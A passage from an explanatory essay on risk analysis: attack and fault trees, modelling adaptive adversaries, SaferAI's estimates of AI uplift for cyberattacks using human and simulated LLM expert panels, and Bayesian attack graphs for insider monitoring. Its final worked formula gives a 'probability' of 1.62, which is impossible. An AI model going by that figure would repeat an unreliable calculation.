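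An analyst without such a record could give "all other causes" a wide range instead of a single figure, but people tend to make their ranges too narrow. Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known engineers to predict the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail, and to give a range with a 50% chance of containing the answer. None of the ranges contained it.

### Treating a choice as a chance event

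An analysis can also omit how people respond to a safeguard. Dams and levees make floods rarer, but people who feel protected build more on the flood plain. Slovic and colleagues report that the average yearly loss can end up larger than it was before the dams. The residents do this without trying to defeat the levee, whereas an adversary might study a defence in order to defeat it.

This was the main issue in a dispute over the first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed in 2006 under a presidential directive that required one every two years. The assessment used a large event tree that ran from a terrorist group's decision to attack to the consequences. Dozens of experts supplied probabilities for the events, including the group's choices. DHS asked the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, to review the method.

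The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticised the department's assessment for mathematical mistakes and for models far more detailed than the data could support, and questioned how it represented terrorists' behaviour. In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), Parnell, Borio and three other members of the review committee explained that the experts had assigned probabilities to the adversary's decisions as if they were assessing an earthquake or a reactor failure.

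The committee wanted such probabilities to be outputs of the analysis rather than inputs. It argued, in a passage quoted in the National Academies' *Improving the Assessment of the Proliferation Risk of Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2013), that experts could sensibly predict an adversary's choice only by analysing the entire decision, and it saw no evidence that they had. It also objected that a fixed probability is wrong for an adversary who can observe the defences and react.

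Parnell and colleagues add that multiplying many small probabilities makes each threat look negligible. They suggest that the same method would have dismissed the attacks of September 11, 2001, because experts would have given a low probability to each of the attackers' choices. This argument is weaker than the objection that the probabilities stay the same when the defences change. Any one detailed scenario is unlikely beforehand, and a tree with many scenarios can still give a substantial total probability.

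A harmless example shows how much that can matter. A child can raid a kitchen tin with ten biscuits or a pantry tin with eight, and nine of the last ten raids were on the kitchen. The parent can either lock the kitchen tin or hang a bell on the child's bedroom door, which would bring the parent downstairs after four biscuits. The expected losses, in biscuits, are:

| | Child's choice treated as chance | Child responds to the defence |
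|---|---|---|
| No defence | 9.8 | 10 |
| Lock on the kitchen tin | 0.8 | 8 |
| Bell on the bedroom door | 4 | 4 |

A child who sees the lock on the tin will go to the pantry instead, which makes the bell twice as good a defence as the lock. The lock would be much better than the bell if the child still went to the kitchen nine times out of ten after the parent locked the tin. The parent's records of past raids were accurate, but they covered only raids made before there was a lock.

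### Letting the model choose

The committee proposed three ways to model the adversary, all of which calculate the choices that best serve the adversary's objectives. The simplest is a decision tree, which distinguishes decisions from chance events. The analyst works backwards from the outcomes, taking the average at each chance event and the best option for whoever is deciding at each decision. The right-hand column of the biscuit table uses this method.

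The committee also suggested a model with three levels. The defender invests in defences that the attacker can see, the attacker responds, and the defender then reacts with whatever those investments have made available. If $L$ is the loss, and $d$, $a$ and $r$ are the defence, the attack and the reaction, the defender wants

$$\min_d \max_a \min_r L(d, a, r)$$

The bell leaves both tins within the child's reach, but it does well in such a model because its benefit comes from the reaction.

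The remaining proposal was a model from game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. The committee's version also randomised the consequences to capture how much they vary. The basic idea is easiest to see if the parent can hide which tin has the lock, and the child has time to try only one. If the parent locks the kitchen tin with probability $q$, the child expects $10(1-q)$ biscuits from the kitchen and $8q$ from the pantry. The parent does best by making these equal:

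$$10(1-q) = 8q \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \tfrac{5}{9}$$

The expected loss is then about 4.4 biscuits, just over half the loss with a visible lock. By the same reasoning, the child should go to the kitchen with probability 4/9, even though the kitchen tin has more biscuits, because the parent is more likely to have locked it. This probability can be calculated without data from past raids, but it depends on the child having worked all this out.

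### The defence of fixed probabilities

That dependence was one of the main points in the department's response to a draft of the review (DHS, 2008). The department objected that the proposed models assume an adversary who knows which early choices will lead to the worst consequences, when even the US government, with a decade of sophisticated modelling, could not always predict those consequences. A realistic model would need data on what the adversary believes will happen, and DHS said that such data did not exist.

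DHS also denied ignoring the fact that adversaries are intelligent. Its experts had discussed terrorists' objectives and decisions before giving their probabilities, and one committee member had agreed in a meeting that an expert could take all of this into account. DHS ran a simpler analysis in parallel, based on several weighted criteria, which matched 75% to 80% of the priorities. This is modest reassurance, since both methods could rest on the same mistaken beliefs about an adversary.

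The committee and DHS also disagreed about uncertainty. The committee wanted experts to give a single probability for each event, because replacing a range with its average would not change the analysis. DHS replied that without the ranges, its leaders would have treated the ranking of threats as much more certain than it was. DHS seems right, because an average may be enough to calculate an expected loss, but it does not show how easily two threats ranked next to each other could swap places.

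Parnell and colleagues said that none of the changes in DHS's 2008 update would alter the committee's assessment of the method. DHS publicly promised to adopt all the review's credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations in future updates.

Ezell and colleagues later defended probabilistic assessment in a journal article. They proposed expected consequences as a useful first indicator of terrorism risk:

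$$\text{risk} = P(\text{attack}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attack}) \times \text{consequences}$$

In their view, all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, so estimating them for an adversary is not fundamentally different from estimating them for a machine.

Gerald Brown, a member of the review committee, and Louis Anthony Cox answered this in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), which points out that an adversary may react to the assessment itself. Suppose that experts rank five attacks by likelihood, and an attacker avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them and the bottom two because they probably won't work. The two attacks ranked most likely then have no chance of happening. If the attacker instead chooses whichever attack the experts rank as most likely to succeed, the ranking comes true,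 but a random ranking would have come true in the same way.

Secrecy does not solve the problem, because attackers can also do research of their own. In another example from Brown and Cox, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%. An undefended success costs 100 units. The defender can reduce this to 10 for one plan or to 20 for both. The attacker wants only to succeed, so an attacker with no further information chooses B. An attacker who can find out in advance whether B will work chooses B if it will and tries A if it won't. The expected losses that follow from their figures are:

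| | No research | Attacker can check B | Attacker can check both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend B heavily | 6 | 18 | 34.2 |
| Defend both lightly | 12 | 14.4 | 14.4 |

Defending B heavily is best only against an attacker who cannot do research. A defender who doesn't know which attacker to expect could follow Brown and Cox's advice and minimise the largest expected loss, which means defending both plans lightly.

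An attacker who can check both plans has a 72% chance of carrying out a successful attack, compared with 60% for one who does no research, so the defender is worse off. Brown and Cox also claim that the defender is safest against the attacker who can check, because that attacker stays at home if neither plan will work. This does lower the probability of an attack from 100% to 72%, but every one of those attacks succeeds.

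Probabilistic methods still have defenders. In *Modeling Adversary Decisions in Nuclear Security Risk Analysis*, Reinhardt and Jha argue that the failures come from poor practice, not from the method itself. They treat game models, scoring systems and other approaches as approximations to one ideal, in which the analyst assigns probabilities to the adversary's objectives, information, capabilities and way of deciding. This seems the best way to settle much of the dispute. The analyst can assign a probability to the child going to the kitchen, provided that it differs for each defence and is revised when the child learns something new. But this approach needs many more probabilities, and many of them concern what the adversary knows and wants.

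### What readers make of a tree

Even if a tree contains every branch and a sensible model of the adversary, its readers still have to understand it. Oliveira and colleagues argue that the language of attack trees makes this difficult. A node can stand for almost anything, so nearly all of a tree's meaning is in its labels, which are not part of the formal language. Two people can therefore agree on the formula $n \lor (t \land p)$ while imagining different events, and someone returning to their own tree may no longer know what they meant.

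One of their examples is a published tree with 24 nodes about an industrial control system. One of its minimal sets consists of a single basic step called "Database", and the node above it is "Incorrect estimates to customers". A reader cannot tell what the attacker does to the database, or whether the incorrect estimates are a way of reaching the goal or a result of it. The tree is small, so the difficulty comes from its labels, and a larger tree with clear labels could be easier to follow.

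Attack trees also have no symbols for several things a risk assessment needs, such as the weakness that makes an attack possible, the asset at risk or the people who would be harmed. They don't show whether the goal at the top belongs to one attacker or several. Oliveira and colleagues contrast attack trees with the risk and security overlay for ArchiMate, a language for diagrams of organisations. The overlay's rules guide the analyst by restricting how elements can be combined, whereas someone drawing an attack tree has no such rules for deciding how to divide a goal and when to stop.

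Some analysts match their nodes to a public catalogue of attack techniques, such as MITRE ATT&CK. This gives different trees a common vocabulary, but the catalogues have their own conceptual problems. Oliveira and colleagues propose instead recording the whole scenario in a database built on an explicit theory of risk, and generating the tree from that. An analyst could then trace each node to a particular kind of event and the people and objects involved. They see similar problems in fault trees and Bayesian networks, so switching to either would not be enough. Their proposal should make trees clearer, and having to name the assets and weaknesses might remind an analyst of a missing branch, but the database would still omit anything nobody thought to enter.

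### Comparing defences with an incomplete tree

A common reply is that analysts mostly use trees to compare defences, and a comparison can be right even when errors make the absolute figures wrong. DHS relied on a similar argument. Its leaders wanted to know the relative risk of different threats, so it divided each risk by the total. It accepted that the committee had found one real mathematical error, but the error changed every threat's risk by the same factor, so it cancelled out. The committee objected that dividing by the total hides how large the risks are.

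A missing branch does not cancel so neatly. Suppose that the branches in the tree lead to an accident with probability $q$ and the missing ones with probability $m$, independently of each other. The true probability is $q + m - qm$, so the difference between two defences that change $q$ to $q_1$ or $q_2$ is

$$(q_1 - q_2)(1 - m)$$

If neither defence affects the missing branches, the one that looks better in the tree is also better in reality, but its benefit may be much smaller than it looks. If $m$ is 0.5, a defence that halves $q$ from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces the true probability only from 0.6 to 0.55. It does not help against an attacker who knows all the routes and has one attempt, because that attacker was already using the missing branch.

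The ranking itself can be wrong when a defence also works against causes missing from the tree. Suppose someone wants to keep boxes dry in a cellar, and their tree includes a burst pipe and a leaking washing machine but not groundwater. New plumbing would reduce the probability of wet boxes from those two causes from 0.4 to 0.1, and putting the boxes on shelves would reduce it to 0.2, so the plumbing ranks higher. But if groundwater would soak the boxes with probability 0.3, and the shelves reduce that to 0.1, the true probability of wet boxes is 0.37 with new plumbing and 0.28 with shelves. An incomplete tree tends to undervalue general protection like the shelves, or the bell on the bedroom door, because it omits the benefit of stopping what the analyst did not foresee.

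The reply also does not help someone who needs an absolute answer, such as whether a particular learner can already make bread, because there is no second figure with the same error to compare against.

For comparisons, the analyst can at least test how much a gap would matter by adding a branch for everything else and raising its probability until the decision changes. If the shelves always cut the groundwater risk to a third, they become the better choice once that risk exceeds about 0.16. Brown and Cox note that information has no value if it cannot change a decision, so the owner of the boxes only needs to know whether the risk is above or below 0.16. An estimate of 0.01 would probably be good enough. An estimate of 0.1 would be too close to the threshold, because experienced mechanics put "all other problems" at about half of what it should have been, and the same error here would mean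 a true risk of about 0.2.

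## Estimating AI's effect on each step of an attack

SaferAI, a research organisation that works on managing the risks of AI, has published the fullest attempt so far to estimate how AI changes each step of an attack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine types of cyberattack in six stages:

1. Choose the scenarios.
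2. Build a model of each one.
3. Estimate the risk without AI, as a baseline.
4. Choose tests that measure what an AI system can do.
5. Estimate how an AI system with a given test score would change each number in the model.
6. Combine the numbers into an expected yearly loss in dollars.

AI companies usually test whether a system has a dangerous capability and add safeguards if it does. Murray and colleagues object that this leaves the harm unmeasured, so nobody can tell whether the safeguards are sufficient. Touzet and colleagues, also at SaferAI, argue that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its result.

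### Four factors and nine scenarios

The expected yearly loss from one type of attack is the product of four factors:

$$\text{loss} = N \times A \times P \times H$$

where $N$ is the number of attackers, $A$ is the number of attempts each makes in a year, $P$ is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and $H$ is the harm from each success. Suppose ten children on a street each make 20 raids a year on a biscuit tin, succeed 30% of the time and get four biscuits from each success. The street loses 240 biscuits a year. If AI raised every factor by a fifth, the loss would rise to about 498, because $1.2^4 \approx 2.07$. Separating the factors also shows whether AI makes attackers better or merely makes more people try.

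Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which sets out the method in full, count 560 possible combinations in their cyber example. The cyber study keeps nine, favouring attacks that are already common, that the attacker could realistically carry out and that AI might make easier. It grades attackers on a scale from the research institute RAND, on which 1 means amateurs and 5 means the most capable states. The last column compares the estimated risk with the AI of October 2025 to the baseline:

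| Attacker level | Type of attack | Target | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email fraud | Small or medium-sized business | Higher (largest rise) |
| 2 | Data theft and extortion | Small or medium-sized organisation | Higher |
| 2 | Stealing access and selling it | Small or medium-sized business | Higher |
| 3 | Disrupting online services | Bank or other large online business | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware | Small company | Higher |
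| 3 | Ransomware | Large company | Lower |
| 4 | Sabotage | Small infrastructure operator | Higher |
| 4 | Sabotage | Large infrastructure operator | Higher |
| 5 | Espionage | Defence contractor | Lower |

The baseline comes from published statistics, case studies and expert review. It is rough because attackers publish little about their failures and victims often keep attacks quiet. It is meant to describe a world where AI cannot solve even the easiest test task in the study, but much of the data covers the two or three years before publication, when some attackers may already have had a little help from AI.

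### A coarser model than an attack tree

Murray and colleagues considered attack trees but decided they were too detailed. Each tree would have to describe one particular network, but data on individual networks are scarce, and AI may help much more against some networks than others. A tree might also need more estimates than experts could supply, and adding the dependencies between so many steps would risk fitting the model to noise.

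The analysts took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attack techniques under 14 broad objectives. An attacker has to achieve every objective in the scenario, so each model has at its top a single AND node that joins those objectives. Where AI would help with some techniques more than others, the analysts split the objective into techniques and joined them with AND, OR or CHOICE. OR assumes that the attacker can try every technique, so it combines them as a fault tree combines failures. CHOICE assumes that the attacker can try only one, as in an attack tree for an attacker with a single attempt.

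The study rejects detailed maps of particular networks more than it rejects trees. Murray and colleagues say in the method paper that they embed parts of fault and event trees in a Bayesian network, which can also represent dependence between steps.

A coarse model requires more complicated judgments from the expert. If an attacker needs to achieve the same objective several times, the expert has to give one probability covering every time, even though the second may be easier once the first has worked. A finer model uses narrower questions. According to the method paper, these can leave out routes that an expert would have allowed for in a broader answer, and experts may each imagine a different mechanism.

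The analysts also set the probability of some preparatory steps to 100%, because an attack without preparation never begins. Experts then have to count any help AI gives with preparation as more attempts or better odds at later steps. An expert who forgets to do this will understate the uplift.

For the other steps, experts assumed that the previous step had succeeded, and the analysts multiplied their estimates. This is correct if success at one step implies success at all the earlier ones, but can be wrong otherwise. In the ten-step cake example from earlier, each success is further evidence that the baker is practised. Considering only the previous step gives $0.5 \times 0.82^9 \approx 0.08$ for the whole cake, but the correct probability is 0.17.

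### From a test score to a probability

No records show how often attackers succeed with AI systems that do not exist yet, so Murray and colleagues tied their estimates to benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. They looked at more than 20 and chose two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. It has no reliable ranking by difficulty, so they had an AI model order the tasks in four ways, gave each task points for its place in each list and added up the points.

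They then asked experts to suppose that a given task was the hardest one an AI system could solve, and to estimate each factor or step for attackers with full access to that system. Solving a task meant succeeding more than nine times in ten. The experts were meant to consider the general abilities such a system would have, since the tasks are only a sample.

A real AI system rarely solves every task up to some level and none above it, so the analysts had to convert its score. The best system they knew of on BountyBench had solved five tasks, at places 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in their ranking. They added the places to get 113, and then found the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose places add up to no more than that:

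$$1 + 2 + \dots + 14 = 105$$

Murray and colleagues therefore treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had actually solved two of those 14 and three harder ones. They acknowledge that the procedure is imperfect, and it is hard to say whether it overstates or understates the system's ability.

Neither benchmark measures how well an AI system deceives people, which is central to email fraud. Email fraud, the scenario with the largest estimated uplift, is therefore among those that the benchmarks fit worst.

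### Nine experts in two rounds

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The study covered only one scenario, ransomware against a small company. Each expert estimated ten numbers at five levels of AI capability, which made 50 questions. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then met online to discuss their reasons, led by skilled forecasters, and afterwards answered the questions again on their own. This is a version of the Delphi method, which alternates private estimates with feedback from the group. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the project, reports that this one scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

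To combine the answers, the analysts turned each expert's range into a probability distribution and sampled from these distributions many times. Each sample used a single expert's answers for every step, which matters when some experts are more pessimistic than others. Suppose one expert gives each of two steps a probability of 0.2, and another gives each 0.8. Averaging the experts at each step and then multiplying gives $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, while multiplying each expert's own answers and then averaging gives $(0.04 + 0.64)/2 = 0.34$.

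The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI system became more capable. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit.

The analysts also checked whether experts who were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they arguably should. The correlation averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, so some experts were probably much too confident. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. With only nine experts, answers like these can noticeably affect the result.

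SaferAI ran a small test of whether reviewers of the baseline figures were paying attention. It falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, and sent all twelve to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to the three false ones. This suggests that the expert was reviewing carefully, although plausible errors would be harder to catch than invented ones.

### Simulated experts

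Murray and colleagues used simulated experts for eight of the nine scenarios because the full set needs thousands of estimates. They prompted the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five people with different backgrounds in cybersecurity. They used one round of estimates because a second had made little difference in early trials. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

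In the small-company scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. These differences multiply because three of the four factors are quantities. If all three were 70% lower, the total would be about 37 times lower ($0.3^3 = 0.027$). The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'.

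The simulated experts also sometimes estimated less uplift for a harder task than for an easier one. This contradicts the question's premise that the AI system could do all the easier tasks too.

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026), the latter of whom had also worked on the SaferAI study, repeated the small-company exercise with newer simulated panels and two rounds of estimates. The panels' estimates were again close to the humans' on probabilities and further from them on numbers of attackers and attempts. Lorenz and Fritz traced one large gap to the wording of a question. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays a ransom and an average payment of $550,000 among those who do. Four of the five simulated experts on each panel started from the product of the two, $165,000, when asked about the size of the ransom. After the question was reworded, the panel that used OpenAI's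 GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median at every capability level. The panel that used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 rose to 1.7 times the human figure at the highest level.

Such a mistake is easy to find and fix with simulated experts, since nobody has to reconvene. But a panel of five personas has much less variety than one of five people. In the first round, different personas on the same AI model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After feedback, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models fell only to 4.4. Agreement among five personas may therefore be little better than one opinion, and the narrow range of their answers is a poor measure of the uncertainty.

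Lorenz and Fritz also tested whether simulated experts could predict an AI system's benchmark score from the scores of other systems. The two leading models they tried did this well, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.98. But across all the models they tested, the simulated experts' ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Predicting a test score from similar scores is much easier than predicting what criminals will do.

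Agreement with human experts is limited evidence too, because human experts disagree. In an earlier SaferAI study, two human panels estimated the same step of an attack and differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1's panel differed from one of these human panels by only 5.0 percentage points.

### Uplift in seven of nine scenarios

The estimated risk was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios with the AI of October 2025, and higher still with a hypothetical system that could solve every task in both benchmarks. Murray and colleagues had left out scenarios where they expected AI to add little, which makes this result less striking.

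The two exceptions were ransomware against large companies and espionage. The simulated experts' reasons were that the AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. For quantities, they calculated the mean of each distribution as

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the ends of the distribution and $m$ is the most likely value. Suppose the baseline for a quantity runs from 0 to 100 and is most likely to be 10. Its mean is about 23. A simulated expert who thinks that AI raises the most likely value to 15, but gives a range of only 10 to 20, produces a mean of 15. The most likely value has gone up by half, and the mean has fallen by more than a third. The simulated experts did often give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, so some of the estimated falls in risk may have nothing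 to do with AI.

The analysts divided each increase among the factors using the logarithm of each factor's change, which turns multiplication into addition. If AI doubles the number of attackers, quadruples the harm and changes nothing else, a third of the increase is attributed to the number of attackers and two thirds to the harm. The factor with the largest share varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. Neither amateurs nor experts consistently gained more from AI.

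The study paired small and large targets to see whether AI would let attackers move to bigger victims. It found no clear sign of this for ransomware. For infrastructure, it estimated that attackers would shift towards large operators, but that the number of successful attacks would grow more against small ones.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but think the estimates may still help rank priorities or show whether a risk is rising or falling. That seems reasonable when the estimates being compared share the same errors, but the two negative results show that even the direction of a change can depend on how an expert sets a range.

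The models also leave out limits on attackers' access to the AI system and improvements in defence, which tends to make the risk look too high. They handle rare, very damaging attacks poorly, which tends to make it look too low. According to SaferAI's summary, nobody had yet checked the models against real incidents. Jackson and colleagues expect such checks to be difficult, because figures for damage vary widely between sources and the usual databases of software flaws don't record whether AI helped. They also expect attacks without AI to become hard to find, which would make it difficult to estimate a baseline.

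The study's figures for current AI are well out of date. They describe a system that solves 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. Progress was already fast by then, since OpenAI's GPT-4o had solved only 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024. The leading systems of late 2026 score far higher on both benchmarks, so the estimates for a system that has mastered both are probably a better guide to the present. The model also gives the same estimate for every system that can solve the hardest task, however much more capable it is.

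### Bottlenecks and their cost

Google DeepMind's method estimates AI's effect on the cost of an attack, not on its probability of success. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and selected seven representative types of attack. They compare these to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. The analyst identifies the expensive steps in each attack, tests how far an AI system reduces their cost, and combines the results into a score for the system. According to SaferAI's method paper, a step counts as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the attack's total resources.

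A wedding cake shows why the most time-consuming steps matter. Suppose the cake takes 20 hours: one to choose a recipe, three to bake and 16 to decorate. An AI system that chooses the recipe instantly saves 5% of the time, while one that halves the decorating time saves 40%. Choosing the recipe is not initially a bottleneck under the 10% rule, but if better tools cut the decorating to one hour, the cake would take five hours and choosing the recipe would be 20% of the work. Analysts therefore have to look for bottlenecks again as AI improves. SaferAI also found that the steps where attackers were most likely to fail changed with the capability of the AI system.

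An unreliable step can still be cheap if the attacker can retry it at little cost until it works. If each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds independently with probability $p$, the average cost of a success is $c/p$, so an AI system helps equally by halving the cost of an attempt or by doubling its probability of success. An attacker who gets only one attempt cares much more about the probability.

Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities to costs because probabilities apply to more kinds of risk and because a single cost figure requires converting time, money and knowledge into the same unit. They accept that cost may be a simpler measure of uplift. Cost also addresses more directly a concern that Rodriguez and colleagues emphasise, that AI could make expensive attacks affordable to people who could not previously mount them.

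Rodriguez and colleagues ran their tests on an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 unpublished challenges, including six of the ten easiest but only one of the 12 hardest. They concluded that it could not yet give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that AI at the time mainly made attacks faster and larger in scale. That result is now out of date. Their question about which steps take attackers the most resources still applies to newer AI systems, although the answer has to be kept current.

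### Starting from the AI system

Both of those methods start from known types of attack, so they are likely to miss new ones. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto and colleagues, 2025) starts from the AI system instead. According to Jackson and colleagues, the assessor reviews the system's capabilities, its subject knowledge, what its tools and access allow it to do, and the areas of life it could affect. The assessor then traces paths forward from the system to possible harms and backward from the harms to the system. The framework considers harm from the system's competence and also from its incompetence, which the cyber studies largely leave out.

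In place of precise probabilities, the assessor chooses from broad bands that each span a large range, and records the reasons in a workbook. The method paper gives the framework's basic formula as

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{exists}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse})$$

The formula allows for dependence between the stages but has no baseline. Some people who misuse the system would have caused the harm without it, so the formula gives the risk from misuse, not the uplift.

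Broad probability bands avoid false precision, but they can hide uplift. If a band runs from 1% to 10%, an AI system could quadruple a probability from 2% to 8% without moving it out of the band. Murray and colleagues complain instead that going through a system so thoroughly can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

### Asking experts for the total

Experts could also skip the steps and estimate the overall risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* did this with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI systems reached several hypothetical capabilities. The fivefold increase is easy to understand, but it doesn't alone show which step the experts thought AI would make easier.

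A commenter on SaferAI's summary argued that asking experts for the total would be more accurate. If attacks became very profitable, many more people might attempt them, and defenders might spend much more on security. Experts can allow for this in a single overall estimate, but a model that multiplies separate factors omits it unless someone adds it. The commenter also thought that benchmark scores were of little use for judging the likely impact of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and that experts would do better with a full description of what a system can do.

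SaferAI replied that its experts found narrow questions easier and agreed on them more readily. The commenter reasonably answered that if experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, which the organisers' model doesn't show. SaferAI accepted that it was unclear whether narrow questions still help once the answers are multiplied together, but pointed out that a total doesn't tell a defender where to spend money. Asking experts for both the total and the step estimates seems better than choosing one. A large gap between an expert's total and the product of the same expert's step estimates would at least show that something was missing from one of them.

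### A population of attackers

All these methods estimate a change across many attackers. Suppose ten children on a street raid biscuit tins, and ten equally skilled children start doing the same because an AI system gave them the idea. The expected loss doubles, although no child's chance of success has changed. Even the success probability is an average over a type of attacker, just as the 0.5 for each step of the cake was an average over practised bakers and beginners.

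An analyst following one person would want to know how success at one step changes the chances of success at the others. Murray and colleagues say that their network can't be used to calculate this, because they estimated only what they needed for the overall probability of success. The network also takes the AI system's benchmark score as its evidence, not what a user has learned from the system. Two attackers of the same type with access to the same AI system therefore get the same estimate, even if one has asked it a single question and the other a thousand.

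## Following how many prerequisites someone has met

The obvious way to follow one person with a tree is to count the steps they have completed, but a higher count can mean less progress. Take the goal

$$d \lor (a \land b \land c)$$

and suppose that someone wants to get to a friend's party. They can accept a lift ($d$), or they can go by bus if they know the address ($a$), the right bus ($b$) and the stop to get off at ($c$). A guest who knows the address and the bus has two of the four things and can't get there. A guest with a lift has one and can. An alarm set to go off at two would pick out the first guest and miss the second.

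Counting the lift as three things would repair this tree, but there are trees that no set of weights can repair. Suppose someone needs light, either from a torch with batteries or from a candle with matches. If $w$ is the weight of each object and $t$ is the total that should mean "has light", then

$$w_{\text{torch}} + w_{\text{batteries}} \ge t \quad\text{and}\quad w_{\text{candle}} + w_{\text{matches}} \ge t$$

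so the four weights add up to at least $2t$. But a torch with matches gives no light, and neither do batteries with a candle. Each of those pairs must therefore weigh less than $t$, which makes the four weights add up to less than $2t$. Both cannot be true.

The structure function gets all these cases right, but it returns only 0 or 1, so it gives the same value to a guest who is missing only the bus stop and one who knows nothing. Researchers in computer security, artificial intelligence and education have looked for measures that take values in between.

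### A tree for each insider

In *Using Attack Trees to Identify Malicious Attacks from Authorized Insiders* (2005), Ray and Poolsapassit wanted to warn administrators early about harm by insiders, people who have permission to use a system. Under an earlier scheme, users had to declare what work they planned to do, and an alarm was raised if they strayed from it. That scheme could not catch someone who did harm while keeping to the declared work. Ray and Poolsapassit therefore start with an attack tree and remove every branch that the user's declared operations could not complete. If no branches remain, the declared work gives the user no known way to do harm. Otherwise, software tracks the user's progress along the remaining branches.

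Each user gets a separate tree. On a shared tree, an AND node would appear complete if one person had met half of its prerequisites and another person had met the other half, even if the two had never communicated. Administrators who suspect that users are working together can keep a shared tree as well.

Progress is a ratio. Every move from one subgoal to the next counts as one unit of effort, and the software divides the moves the user has made by the moves the route requires. At an OR node it uses the branch with the highest ratio, and at an AND node it adds the branches together. In one example, the goal requires two branches. The user has made two of three moves on the first and one of five on the second, and two more moves connect the branches to the goal, so the ratio is

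$$\frac{2 + 1}{3 + 5 + 2} = \frac{3}{10}$$

This improves on a plain count because it doesn't add together steps from alternative routes. However, Ray and Poolsapassit are wrong to call the ratio the probability that the attack will succeed, because it counts all moves equally, however hard they are, and a user who has made three moves may not intend to make a fourth. Using the most advanced branch can also hide a shorter route. Someone who has made five of ten moves on a long route gets a ratio of about a half, even if an untouched alternative would take a single move.

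The evidence for the method is slight. Ray and Poolsapassit give proofs that the pruning keeps the right branches, but had not yet built a prototype or run simulations. They exclude attacks that rely on information from outside the computer system. They also acknowledge that the ratio can never fall, even when an administrator acts to make the attack less likely.

### Updating on observed events

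In 2012, Poolsappasit and Ray returned to the problem with Rinku Dewri and replaced the ratio with probabilities. *Dynamic Security Risk Management Using Bayesian Attack Graphs* uses a Bayesian network in which each node is a condition that an attacker may have achieved. Nodes are still either AND or OR, but meeting the conditions below a node only makes that node possible, and a table gives the probability that the attacker then achieves it. When an administrator observes that someone has achieved one condition, the network updates the probabilities of the others, including both what may happen next and what has probably happened already.

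Their smallest example has four nodes. An attacker is active with probability 0.7. An active attacker completes a first step with probability 0.85 and a second with probability 0.7. The first step alone leads to the goal with probability 0.65, and the second always does. Before anyone observes anything, the probability of the second step is $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$ and that of the goal is about 0.606. If the administrator then finds that the attacker has reached the goal, the probability that the second step occurred rises to

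$$\frac{1 \times 0.49}{0.606} \approx 0.81$$

In this example, no step can occur unless an attacker is active, so observing one step raises the probability of an attacker from 0.7 to 1. It would also have risen to 1 from 0.01. That may suit a step with no innocent explanation, but most of what people learn has many innocent explanations. Poolsappasit and colleagues suggest replacing the zeros in the tables with small values to allow for unknown attacks, and an analyst could allow for innocent causes in the same way. The starting probability would then matter a great deal, and in their method it is the administrator's subjective belief.

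Their formula for several observations has a more basic problem, because it treats the observed events as independent. Take the earlier network, in which half the bakers are practised and a practised baker does each step well with probability 0.9. After someone has watched a baker knead and shape a loaf well, the formula gives the probability that the baker is practised as

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.5} = 1.62$$

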